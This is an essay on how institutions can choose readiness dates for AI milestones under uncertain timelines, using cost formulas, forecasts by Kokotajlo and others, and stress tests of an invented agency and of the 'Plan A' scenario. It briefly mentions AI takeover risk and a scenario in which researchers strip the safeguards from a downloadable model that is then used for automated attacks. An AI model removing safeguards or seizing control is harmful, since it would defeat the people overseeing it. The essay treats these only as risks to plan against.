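Suppose the agency that supervises AI companies thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive in each January from 2028 to 2032. Running its laboratory and secure computers before anyone needs them costs €20 million a year. Each year without them after the milestone causes €60 million in damage. The formula gives 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. The probability that the milestone will have arrived is 20% by January 2028 and 40% by January 2029, so it passes 25% in January 2029.

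| Readiness date | Average years late | Average years early | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0 | 2.0 | €40 million |
| January 2029 | 0.2 | 1.2 | €36 million |
| January 2030 | 0.6 | 0.6 | €48 million |
| January 2031 | 1.2 | 0.2 | €76 million |
| January 2032 | 2.0 | 0 | €120 million |

An agency that aimed for the median date, January 2030, would lose €12 million more on average than one that aimed for January 2029. This agency cannot be ready before July 2029, even if it starts in January 2027 and nothing goes wrong. Because expected cost keeps rising after January 2029, it should start as soon as it can. The table also shows that each month saved between January 2029 and January 2030 is worth €1 million on average, so the agency could reasonably pay a builder up to that much to finish a month sooner.

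Under Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI as of March 2026, the best readiness date depends on the ratio of the two costs. If being a year late costs the same as being a year early, *F* is 50% and the best date is his median, 2030. If being late costs about 2.7 times as much, *F* is 27% and the date is 2028. If it costs nine times as much, *F* is 10% and the date is 2027. An institution that thought being late was about 2.7 times as costly should have aimed for 2028, even though Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance that TED-AI would not have arrived by then.

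If instead being a year early did nine times as much harm as being a year late, the institution should wait for the 90th percentile, which is after 2050. That is more than twenty years later than the best date when the two harms are equal, whereas making lateness nine times as harmful moves the date only three years earlier, because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. An institution that modestly misjudges these harms will therefore miss its best date by less if it overestimates the harm of being late.

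Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed the probabilities. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. At 35%, it is best to be ready by the end of 2027 if each year of being late is at least about 1.9 times as bad as each year of being early. At 65%, it is best even if a year late is only about half as bad as a year early. Under the March probabilities, a year late had to be around nine times as bad to justify the same target.

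### The two-scenario version

Many institutions compare only a fast scenario and a slow one. Suppose the electricity regulator could pay operators an extra €10 million to replace the old software by mid-2028 instead of December 2029. In the fast scenario, this would prevent €100 million of damage from attacks, for a net saving of €90 million. In the slow scenario, the operators would have met the milestone anyway and the regulator would have wasted €10 million. If *p* is the probability of the fast scenario, hurrying pays when

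*p* × 90 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which is true whenever *p* is above 10%. If the regulator's staff put it at 30%, hurrying gains €20 million on average, even though seven times out of ten the extra money buys nothing. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the programme in 2031 would most likely see only the waste, and might wrongly conclude that the decision had been a bad one.

This version needs less agreement about probabilities. If one staff member puts the fast scenario at 15% and another puts it at 60%, both should vote to hurry as long as the threshold for hurrying is below 15%. They would need to settle their disagreement only if the threshold were between their two estimates.

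### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula for the readiness date assumes that each year of being late does the same harm and each year of being early adds the same cost. In practice, both vary. If AI keeps improving after the milestone, a second year without defences is probably worse than the first, which is a reason to aim earlier. The cost per year can also rise the earlier the agency prepares. Secure computers bought in 2027, for example, may be too small for the models of 2030, and the agency would have to replace them.

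Some losses happen all at once. Suppose one attack soon after the milestone would do €400 million of damage, whether the defences were a month or two years late. If protection costs €20 million a year, it is worth having in any year when the milestone has more than about a 5% chance of arriving, since 5% of 400 is 20. That calculation doesn't depend on which year is most likely. People insure their houses for the same reason, without predicting when a fire will start.

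The formula also assumes that the institution knows the probabilities. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities they could measure was at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, a preliminary check with more data had raised the figure to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The November result uses a different measure, so it doesn't contradict the earlier figures, but an institution that set its readiness date from the February figure would have had to reconsider it twice within the year.

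Outsiders can only partly check the evidence behind the November change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving competitors details that could speed up their own work. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google point to slower progress. A regulator that gave both sides some weight would have a wide range of probabilities and no good way to narrow it. The cost formula depends on agreed probabilities, but planners have other methods for choosing without them.

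Preparation may also fail. In the regulator's example, replacing the software prevented all €100 million of damage. If it prevented only half, the €10 million would pay off once the fast scenario's probability exceeded 20%, and if it prevented a fifth, the threshold would be 50%. If it prevented a tenth or less, the replacement would not be worth buying even if the fast scenario were certain. A rushed plan is more likely to have this problem, so the regulator should estimate how much damage a rushed replacement would prevent before estimating how likely the fast scenario is.

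Finally, the formula assumes that the plan cannot affect the milestone's date. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent that may speed up development. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace, which chip makers turned into a shared schedule. An electricity regulator's software programme will not make AI arrive sooner, but a government that announces a race to reach AGI by 2028 might, and it would then have less time to prepare.

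### RAND's "asymmetry of costs"

Sarma and colleagues' RAND review discusses the common argument that decision-makers should plan for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and institutions are not ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, AI could fail in settings where mistakes are disastrous, and countries with more coherent strategies could pull ahead. If the transformation comes in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and ways of monitoring AI, all of which it can use in the meantime.

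There are also serious arguments against preparing for the faster timeline. Money and staff assigned to a speculative scenario can't be used for present problems. Premature or badly designed rules can entrench the largest companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can, and restrictions on open-source models can leave power with a few leading laboratories. Rules might also stop defenders from using the AI tools they already have, or discourage researchers from pursuing projects that nobody will ever hear about. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers easily give these harms too little weight because they are diffuse and take years to appear, whereas a disaster is vivid and people can trace it to a failure to prepare.

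The arguments for and against early preparation are largely about different measures. The argument for it cites laboratories, staff and monitoring, while most of the harm cited against it comes from rules. Acting too early does more harm with some measures than with others. If each year a testing laboratory is late does nine times as much harm as each year it is early, Kokotajlo's March forecast gives a readiness date of 2027. If a licensing law that keeps start-ups out of the market does as much harm for each year it is early as for each year it is late, the same forecast gives 2030. A government with a single view of AI timelines can therefore sensibly set readiness dates three years apart for the two measures.

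Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using numbers. They favour actions that are valuable in every scenario, but make an exception for security, where they say policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They think being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building a way to test for it too soon. They don't say how much worse, but this makes little difference on Kokotajlo's March forecast. If it is three times as bad, the year to prepare for is 2028, and if it is thirty times as bad, the year is 2027 or earlier.

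Unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that move with a worker between employers take years to legislate and set up. Some would let jobs policy follow observed effects such as layoffs and falling wages, but a government that waited for mass layoffs before starting would leave people unprotected during the worst of them.

The worry that officials will overreact to vivid dangers deserves some doubt. US federal agencies were slow to prepare for quantum-resistant encryption, although the danger was well known and the government had set a target years before. Officials have to defend early spending in the next budget, but they may have left the job by the time anyone notices that they prepared too late. Overreaction and delay both happen, so an institution would do better to look at its own record than to assume it leans one way.

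### When a named year passes quietly

Early warnings can damage an institution's credibility. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, Ord warned that naming a single year raises the chance that the year will pass without incident. People may then dismiss the forecasters, and everyone associated with them, as having been wrong. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many people had heard of *AI 2027* and so many news outlets had reported it as a firm prediction. He observed that forecasters may intend a named year as the median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

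Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025, more than seven months after its publication, to say that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year.

Since Ord's essay, these forecasters have returned to 2027. The title of their November 2026 update says that the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, looks like it "will happen in 2027 after all". Yet their figures leave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. If 2027 passes without either, they will have named the wrong year twice and will probably lose more credibility than Ord feared in March. They could also lose credibility if their warning helps persuade companies or governments to slow development, because few people are likely to remember that the forecast assumed nobody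 would.

An institution can avoid much of this harm because it comes from what people announce, not from what they prepare. The electricity regulator can order operators to replace their software by mid-2028 because a capable attacker *might* exist by then. It does not need to predict that one will, and the order will still have been reasonable if none appears. Campaigners and forecasters are less able to avoid the harm because their work consists largely of public claims.

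Mowshowitz asks for plans that work in either case. In his view, a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. An agency that hired its entire staff on contracts ending in December 2027 would make the second mistake, because it would be well prepared for 2027 but have no staff left if the events came in 2028.

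### Does a large enough loss justify any spending?

Sarma and colleagues also object that anyone who takes the asymmetry of costs to extremes can defend almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The cost formula seems open to this objection. As the cost of being late grows without limit, *c*_E / (*c*_E + *c*_L) falls towards zero, which implies that the institution should be ready before there is any chance that the milestone has arrived.

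A higher ratio changes the readiness date less than it seems to. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, a ratio of nine to one already gave 2027. A ratio of a million to one could bring that date forward at most to the present, and no institution can be ready sooner than its lead times allow.

The objection is stronger against budgets. A budget should depend on both the size of the possible loss and how much the spending lowers its probability. Suppose a loss of €1 trillion could happen only in the fast scenario, which has a 10% probability. A measure that lowers the chance of the loss in that scenario by one percentage point is worth up to €1 billion, which is 10% of 1% of €1 trillion. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth up to €100,000. Further spending also tends to achieve less. The agency's first €10 million might pay for a laboratory that finds serious faults in new models,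 while its tenth €10 million might pay for repeating other people's tests. The agency should stop spending when another euro would reduce the expected loss by less than a euro.

This reply works for most institutions, but it is incomplete when the feared loss is human extinction. Someone who values the whole human future can count that loss as so large that a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would justify any budget. Nobody could measure a reduction that small, so nobody could refute the claim that a plan achieves it.

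Spending is still limited because all the measures come out of the same budget. If they all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, its size cancels out of the comparison, and the agency should buy whatever reduces its probability most per euro. A measure with a tiny effect is then a worse purchase than an equally priced one with a larger effect. It might even do harm, as when a rule meant to prevent AI-assisted attacks also keeps useful AI tools from defenders. If the intended benefit is too small to measure, the institution can't be confident that the rule does more good than harm.

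### Does effort achieve more if AI comes soon?

A separate argument for focusing on early dates is that people may be able to make more difference if powerful AI arrives soon. Few people will have worked on its dangers by then, so each of them may count for more. The danger may also be greater, which would leave more of it to prevent.

Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill examine this argument in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. They define *leverage* as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is correct, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. They consider three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

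In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds the most advanced AI, in a world much like the present one, without binding international agreements or major US government spending on AI safety research. By 2035, different companies may lead, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and governments have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

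Taylor and MacAskill agree that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI systems seizing control from people, but argue that longer timelines leave more time to learn and to gather money and staff. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the work on AI risk, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be between 2.1 and 6 times as large after eight years.

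They also ask how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover, because preventing one is worth more if what follows is better. They estimate the chance of a nearly ideal future by multiplying four probabilities: that a handful of people do not take control of almost everything, that no other catastrophe such as a pandemic or great-power war ruins civilisation, that enough people with good values have power, and that society does not then go wrong in reflecting on or reconciling its values.

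| Chance of a nearly ideal future, if there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 one. Short timelines are worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than the figure she gives, possibly because she rounded them. Using 0.16 would lower the 90% to about 75%.) Taylor and MacAskill roughly agree on the ratios, but Taylor's absolute figures are three to five times MacAskill's. They differ most on the probability that people with good enough values would have power, which Taylor put at 57% for 2027 and MacAskill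 at 16%.

If the two scenarios were equally likely, the ratios imply that someone who could lower the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this, but they doubt that funders could. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be the scarce resource, and it is hard to see how new projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in so little time. With more years, funders can expand gradually, and might eventually be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour long timelines such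 as 2045.

Taylor and MacAskill caution against relying heavily on their figures. With a slightly different model, or on a different day, they might have ranked the short scenario highest. They consider their main contribution to be the reminder that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what comes afterwards, which is true even if every number in the table is wrong.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, covers more of the arguments and gives slightly more weight to short timelines. One of his reasons is that most of the danger may lie in the fast scenario even if it is less likely. If the fast scenario has a 30% probability and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the slow one has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the fast scenario accounts for almost two-thirds of the total risk. Someone more pessimistic could draw the opposite conclusion. If catastrophe is 99% likely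 in the fast scenario and 60% likely in the slow one, nearly all the good outcomes are in the slow one, and effort may be better spent there. People choosing which timeline to work on therefore need to consider where their work could still change the outcome, as well as how risky each scenario is.

Delaney suggests acting as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. The cost formula gives the same percentile when being a year late is 2.3 times as bad as being a year early. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, the 30th percentile is early 2029, about a year before the median. The two methods agree partly by luck, because Delaney was considering where people can have the most impact and did not calculate the harm of being early or late. He calls his rule very simplistic and thinks staff at leading AI companies should focus on earlier dates than high-school students, even if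 both groups have the same forecast.

### Projects that take years to pay off

In his Forethought essay, Ord says institutions should hedge by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do far too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging to betting on short timelines, and so neglect projects that need five years or more.

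Ord gives the example of writing a book. He estimated that it takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for readers to act on it, and that there was a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. Even if the book were worthless in that case, the risk would reduce its expected value by only 20%. Ord had once thought it was too late to write another book, but he now finds that argument much weaker.

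The result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Five years from Ord's essay is March 2031, which is after the median of Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, so on that forecast a book would keep less than half its value. An author whose best alternative would pay off immediately should write the book if it is worth at least 1.25 times as much by Ord's odds, or more than about twice as much by Kokotajlo's. Options often differ in value by that much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines. He also notes that fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will in future, so work that has an effect now may be worth more, which counts against slow projects.

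In *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Todd thinks that many people should build up their influence into the 2030s, even though that may be too late. He estimates that investing in skills, organisations and movements can make someone roughly ten times as effective. A tenfold gain would justify waiting if the chance of being in time were above 10%. This threshold is the same as the regulator's, but here it favours the slow scenario, so a large enough difference in payoff can justify preparing for either date.

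One reader of Ord's essay agreed with much of it but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that plans for the near future are easier to aim well because less will have changed, and that people think more practically about events that are close. His most useful point for institutions is that work done for short timelines usually stays valuable if AI takes longer, while work done for long timelines is less useful if AI comes sooner. Another reader objected that acting on short timelines can do harm, arguing that AI companies have advanced the technology by using the belief that powerful AI is coming soon as a reason to build it themselves.

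### Eight years and two years

The leverage argument helps little in choosing between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Taylor and MacAskill compared scenarios eight and ten years apart. Spread evenly, their 30–50% difference between 2027 and 2035 would be roughly 7–11% over two years, far less than their uncertainty. Even this stretches the figures, since their estimates rise and then fall, and the note doesn't show how they change from year to year. At 10–25% annual growth, resources would be 1.2 to 1.6 times as large after two years. China is unlikely to build an independent chip industry in that time, and governments are unlikely to complete a decade's worth of adjustment to AI.

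Political change is an exception, because it can come suddenly. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI might find it more practical to plan for longer timelines. A new US president takes office in January 2029, between the regulator's two dates, so a campaigner for American AI legislation might have good reason to treat mid-2028 and mid-2030 as very different scenarios. The gap makes hardly any difference to someone who starts a book in January 2027 that will take five years to write, since it would come too late for both.

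The electricity regulator has a duty to protect the grid and can't choose to work on whichever scenario offers the most leverage. The consequences of acting too late or too early matter much more to its decision, as does how well early work keeps its value. Most of that work would keep its value over two years. Software that operators install by mid-2028 would still protect the grid in mid-2030 with ordinary updates, but installing it in December 2029 would be too late for an attack in 2028.

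## How is a plan tested against an earlier date, step by step?

An institution may be right to prepare for an earlier date and still be unable to meet it. Its staff can check this by putting the earlier milestone into their existing plan and seeing what fails. The procedure below combines the slack rule with methods that military planners and bank supervisors already use.

1. State the milestone, and list what people must be able to use when AI reaches it.
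2. List the assumptions the plan depends on, and pick out those that could fail.
3. Move the milestone earlier without shortening any lead time.
4. Change whatever else would be different if AI arrived that soon.
5. Find the earliest arrival for which the plan would still be ready.
6. Repair the plan by reordering its tasks, substituting quicker ones or building an interim version.
7. Check that the repaired plan still works if AI arrives at the later date.

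### Where the steps come from

The list of assumptions comes from *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. They called an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change the plan significantly, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. Planners should worry most about assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

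The electricity regulator assumes that the grid will still run on computers in 2030, which is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. It may also assume that the programme's manager will stay until the end, which is vulnerable but not load-bearing, because she might well leave but somebody else could take over. Its assumption that the automated coder will arrive in mid-2030 is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Such assumptions are easy to miss because planners often state them as facts. To find them, one of Dewar's techniques was to search a plan for the words "will" and "must". For example, "Parliament will pass the bill in 2028" is a forecast, even if it appears in a project schedule.

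Moving the milestone is simple arithmetic, but project managers who hear that a deadline is now two years earlier often shorten their task estimates without good reason. A building project that needed eighteen months before the forecast changed still needs eighteen months afterward. Any real saving belongs in the repair step, where someone has to explain how the work will go faster.

The search for the earliest arrival is borrowed from *reverse stress tests*, which British regulators began requiring of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In an ordinary stress test, a bank calculates its losses from a given shock, such as a deep recession. In a reverse stress test, it starts from the failure of its business and works back to the events that could cause that failure. Managers therefore can't pass by choosing a shock they already know the bank can withstand.

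### What else changes when AI comes sooner

A fast scenario differs from a slow one in more than its dates. If the milestone arrives in January 2028, the second group of EU duties will not yet apply, and the US presidential election will still be ahead. Fast-growing AI companies will be competing for the engineers a regulator needs. Legislators will have seen fewer of the minor accidents that might have persuaded them to act.

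Some tasks might go faster in an emergency, however. Mowshowitz points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Covid made lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments possible within months, although almost nobody had thought them politically realistic. An agency could reasonably test its plan a second time with emergency lead times, but only for tasks that an emergency would speed up. In an emergency, a parliament can pass a bill in a week if someone has already drafted it, but training a specialist or building a secure computing centre would still take longer.

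Planners who agree on the date can still disagree about who will act. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a plan for short timelines that relies mainly on AI companies and on researchers who can influence them. A reader replied that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. The reader thought the US government's response was too uncertain to rule out and suggested a second plan for the same date, in which the government closely supervises AI development, restrains the race between companies and greatly improves their security. An institution that depends on government action should test its plan under both assumptions.

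### Testing the agency's plan

The agency that supervises AI companies has four tasks, all starting in January 2027. It would be ready in July 2029 if nothing went wrong. The milestone arrives in January 2030 in the agency's slow scenario and in January 2028 in its fast one.

The institution's staff begin by listing what they must be able to do on the earlier date: get access to a company's model, test it, run it where it can't be stolen, and respond to an incident at any hour. The original plan names one way to do each. Inspection powers, for example, are one way to get access, but there may be quicker ones.

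Next, the staff identify the plan's assumptions. The agency assumes that the milestone will arrive in 2030, that companies will admit inspectors only if the law compels them, and that a dangerous model will be inside a company. It also assumes that every task will finish on schedule. The plan depends on that assumption, which could easily prove false for a new agency. Before moving the milestone, the staff can test what happens if each task takes a third longer than planned.

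| Task | Lead time with overrun | Finished | Slack for January 2028 | Slack for January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection powers | 32 months | September 2029 | −20 months | +4 months |
| Test laboratory | 24 months | January 2029 | −12 months | +12 months |
| Secure computing | 40 months | May 2030 | −28 months | −4 months |
| Incident rota | 8 months | September 2027 | +4 months | +28 months |

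The secure computing would be late even in the slow scenario, as it would be with any overrun above 20%, so the agency has a problem whether or not AI comes sooner.

The overruns move the earliest arrival the agency would be ready for from July 2029 to May 2030. Working backwards also shows which fixes would help. Finishing the laboratory six months sooner would not bring readiness forward, because the agency would still be waiting for the computing. If the agency found another way to run models safely, its readiness date without overruns would move to January 2029, when the inspection powers arrive. It would then need a substitute for those powers before a faster laboratory made any difference.

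All four tasks already start at once, so the agency can't save time by reordering them and looks for substitutes instead. Companies might agree to voluntary access within six months, the agency could have outside testers under contract within nine, and it could rent secure computing from a specialist firm within ten.

| Substitute | Lead time | Finished | Slack for January 2028 | Slack with a one-third overrun |
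|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | 6 months | July 2027 | +6 months | +4 months |
| Contracted testers | 9 months | October 2027 | +3 months | None |
| Rented computing | 10 months | November 2027 | +2 months | About −1 month |

If the work stays on schedule, the agency would now be ready in November 2027, twenty months sooner than before. If the work takes a third longer than planned, the testers would start in the month the milestone arrived, and the rented computing would come more than a month after the milestone. The agency could cover that gap by having the testers work temporarily on the company's own computers. The testers would then have to trust machines the company controls, which may be tolerable for six weeks but not for two years.

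These dates also depend on the agency having enough people. If one team had to arrange the access, then the testers, then the computing, it would need 25 months and finish in February 2029. The agency needs three teams working at the same time, as well as the people working on the original tasks.

Each substitute is also worse than what it replaces. A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when the agency starts asking awkward questions. Contracted testers may want future work from the companies whose models they test, and renting computers means trusting another firm with a model worth stealing. The staff should go back to their original list and check whether each substitute would let them do what they need to do. For example, an agreement that lets a company choose which models to show gives the agency very little access, even if it is signed on time.

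Finally, the agency has to check the repaired plan against January 2030. If it cancelled the inspection law because companies were cooperating, then in the slow scenario it would still depend on access that any company could end. It should continue all the original tasks and treat the substitutes as temporary. This could be difficult, since members of parliament may see less need for a law while companies are giving access voluntarily.

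The substitutes could also delay the permanent system. That system has six months of slack, and if the engineers building the secure computing spent longer than that arranging the rental for 2028, it would be late for 2030. But the rental can also help in the slow scenario. A contract from November 2027 to July 2029 would last until the permanent system was due, and an option to extend it by ten months would cover the one-third overrun. The agency could then run models in January 2030 even if its own computers were four months late.

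### Plan A, a published plan with a deadline

The agency is invented, but the same test works on a real proposal. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

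Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, calls this kind of writing "scenario scrutiny". He said on the Lawfare podcast in August that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone works out in detail how to carry them out. Plan A therefore includes a year-by-year account, in which Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes the deal with China in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. AI development stops for about six months while they set this up, then continues slowly until the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Development then stops again, and these expert-level AIs spend years on alignment research.

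Kokotajlo places the deal about a year before companies would otherwise have automated AI research, which puts automation in about 2030. Suppose they automate it in 2028 instead.

| Step in Plan A | When it happens | If companies automate AI research in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency law and other small reforms | 2027 | In time, but the companies are still racing |
| Devices for monitoring data centres | 1–2 years of work from July 2026 | In time or nearly so, if the work started at once |
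| Presidential election dominated by AI | November 2028 | Probably too late |
| Agreement with China | 2029 | Late |
| Pause to set up inspections | About six months in 2029 | Late |
| Pause at the level of top human experts | Mid-2030s | AI may already have passed that level |

The estimate for the monitoring devices comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. Most of the other steps fail because they can't start until a new president takes office in January 2029. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that going from automated research to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year, though he was very unsure. If companies automated research in early 2028, superintelligence might already exist when the new president took office.

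This is a reasonable test of the plan, because some of its authors expect AI to arrive about that soon. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July, Kokotajlo put even odds on fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. By his median, the deal comes slightly too late. The scenario instead uses project lead Thomas Larsen's median for superintelligence, which was 2030. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that the group chose a different year from the one in *AI 2027* because it was uncertain about timelines. In November, members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts even earlier, so a 2028 test is now fairly mild.

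Kokotajlo gave a partial answer when he told 80,000 Hours that he now wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. One reason was that a company might make a breakthrough while the two governments were still negotiating. He also thought China would take the United States more seriously if it had already accepted burdensome rules of its own. But slowing American companies would let China catch up a little.

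Under this procedure, he would reorder the plan. One rule he suggests would limit the share of its computing power a company can use for research, for example to 20%, with the rest serving customers. He thinks this is ambitious but that work on it could start immediately. Whether the rule would come soon enough depends on how fast Washington could act. If it took two years from his July interview, it would take effect in July 2028, which is early enough if automation arrives at the end of 2028 but too late if it arrives at the beginning.

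He also has a substitute for the monitoring devices. When the interviewer said that Plan A needs technology that does not yet exist at scale, he disagreed, saying that inspectors could go to the data centres today and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off. That would be very expensive, because the same chips serve paying customers. He estimated that a crash programme would take six to eighteen months to get the new, monitored data centres working. If the right devices were ready in advance, existing centres could keep serving customers during that time but could not carry out large training runs.

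The devices therefore reduce what the governments must give up under the deal, but the deal could start without them. It can't start without both governments' consent, which engineering can't replace. As written, Plan A can handle automation in 2029 at the earliest, provided both governments are willing to turn the chips off as soon as they sign. The AI Futures Project gave Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. About ten of the group's live exercises tried it out, but they all began after the United States and China had informally agreed, so they didn't test whether the two would agree in time.

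Readers have also found assumptions that Plan A depends on. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan needs the 2028 presidential candidates to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, when most politicians see them as separate. The same commenter asked why a government that found AI companies too powerful wouldn't take them over. If either objection is right, Plan A could fail even if AI research is not automated until 2035.

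The last check is whether starting earlier would still make sense in a slow scenario. Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should not want anything like it. That is fair for the deal itself, since switching off data centres to avoid a danger decades away would be a huge waste. Buying the monitoring devices early is much less risky. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Governments would therefore have spent a modest amount early if superintelligence is ten years away, and would have removed one of the reasons for refusing a deal if it is two years away.

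A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished the authors had described how the ideal plan changes with the observed rate of progress. The test suggests a rough answer. If automation looks likely before 2029, domestic rules and hand inspections have to come first, and the full agreement is negotiated while they are in place.

### Using scenarios that other people have written

An institution can test its plan against published scenarios. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios for stress-testing their policies. The scenarios differ in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control the most advanced AI. Each has two endings, making ten in all. The think tank's staff and fellows drafted the scenarios, and independent experts commented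 on them in structured feedback sessions. Such a review can catch implausible stories, but it doesn't show that any of the ten is likely.

Each scenario's list of assumptions is the most useful part for a planner, because it shows what else should change when the date changes. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, their systems remain unreliable at long tasks, businesses take years to adopt them, and investors lose patience. An agency that used "Plateau" as its slow scenario would have to ask whether parliament would still fund a laboratory after enthusiasm for AI had faded.

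One ending of "Plateau" would also severely test the agency's repaired plan. In mid-2027 an AI company unexpectedly succeeds with an enormous training run. Four months later a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards without making it less capable, and automated attacks soon overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

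This happens a month before the agency's fast date, in the scenario that is supposed to have no rapid progress. The agency would have its voluntary access, contracted testers and rented computers, but they would do little good because the dangerous model would already be on thousands of other people's machines. The agency had assumed that such a model would be inside a company, and moving the milestone earlier would never have revealed that this assumption fails. The result is simpler and worse for the electricity regulator, because its operators would still be using the old control-room software and would not finish replacing it for another two years.

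Written scenarios go out of date. In "Plateau", progress levels off further by late 2026, but METR's November study found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. An institution could still use the chain of events in the "Plateau" ending, since a company can release a model and lose control of it at any rate of progress. But the institution would need to choose new dates and check which of the listed assumptions have already proved false.

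Scenarios by the same authors can also be tested against each other. In *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research during 2027, two years before the deal in Plan A. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of Plan A, recommended removing its dates so that readers would concentrate on the details instead of the year 2040. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can tell this kind of story properly without dates. A stress test clearly needs them, because without dates in Plan A, no one could have noticed that the deal comes after one of its authors expects the danger.

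### How the test can give the wrong answer

The result depends on how accurate the lead times are. All three of the agency's substitutes would finish within the twelve months available, which ought to make a reviewer suspicious, because staff who know the deadline may have worked backwards from it without realising. It would be safer to ask for estimates before announcing the fast date, and to ask people who have done the same job elsewhere how long it took. The one-third overrun is also only a round number. An agency whose last two computing projects each took twice as long as planned should use 100%, which would delay the rented computing until September 2028.

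Overruns also tend to occur together. If skilled people are scarce, the agency will struggle to staff the laboratory, find contractors and build the secure computing centre at the same time. A planner who treats the three delays as independent will underestimate the chance that all the tasks are late. Substitutes that need the same scarce people as the original tasks give less protection than they appear to.

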